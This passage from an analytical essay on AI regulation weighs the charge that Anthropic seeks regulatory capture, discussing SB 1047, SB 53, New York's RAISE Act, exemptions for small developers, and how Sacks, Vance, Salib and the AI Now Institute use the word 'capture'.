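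| What does the company ask for in private? | Terms that are harder on its rivals | The leaked draft was softer than the public framework, for Anthropic as well as its rivals |
| Who else wants the rule? | Only companies that would gain from it | Hinton and Bengio, who run no commercial laboratory, supported SB 1047 |
| Who applies the standards? | The companies, or people they pay | Under the leaked draft, evaluators whom the laboratory might pay |

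The first four answers count against the charge as Sacks made it. The last is a reason for concern, but lax evaluators would help a start-up as much as Anthropic, so it supports the complaint that companies want weak rules. These answers could change if a legislature extended the thresholds to smaller firms, or if Anthropic's lobbying on the bills now before Congress turned out to differ from its essays.

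### Who gains when the charge defeats a rule

Who gains from defeating a rule depends on whether it exempts small developers. In the worked example, where compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, defeating the rule saves the small firms from ruin. If developers that spend less than $500 million are exempt, defeating it saves the four large firms a combined $80 million a year and saves the small firms nothing. SB 53, RAISE and Anthropic's June framework are all closer to the second case, so politicians who attack such rules as a gift to incumbents are mostly protecting incumbents from an expense.

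In a June 2025 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Peter Salib replied to critics of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. He agreed with many of their objections but argued that both bills were far better than the average AI bill, so defeating them would probably lead to worse law or none. His prediction has proved partly right. California replaced SB 1047 with a milder law, and New York kept RAISE only after removing its ban on risky releases. Critics who objected that the original bills would burden companies could reasonably call this an improvement, but people who wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model got less than the original bills offered.

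The charge now also appears alongside arguments that companies make on their own behalf. Vance told the Paris summit both that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that incumbents were often behind the demand for it. The first claim is close to the argument that Birhane and colleagues found most often in the news articles they studied. The AI Now Institute, whose director had complained at Bletchley of complete industry capture, describes attacks on regulation for hindering innovation as part of a "total reversal" in American federal policy, with a growing chill in the EU. The institute uses "industry capture" to mean that companies have persuaded governments to leave them alone, whereas Sacks means that a company has persuaded governments to regulate.

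The administration has sometimes acted against the large companies. It opposed the antitrust exemption they wanted and held up models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But it also settled for a voluntary accord with six of the largest AI companies, so companies that wanted no binding duties avoided them, even though officials said they were resisting capture.
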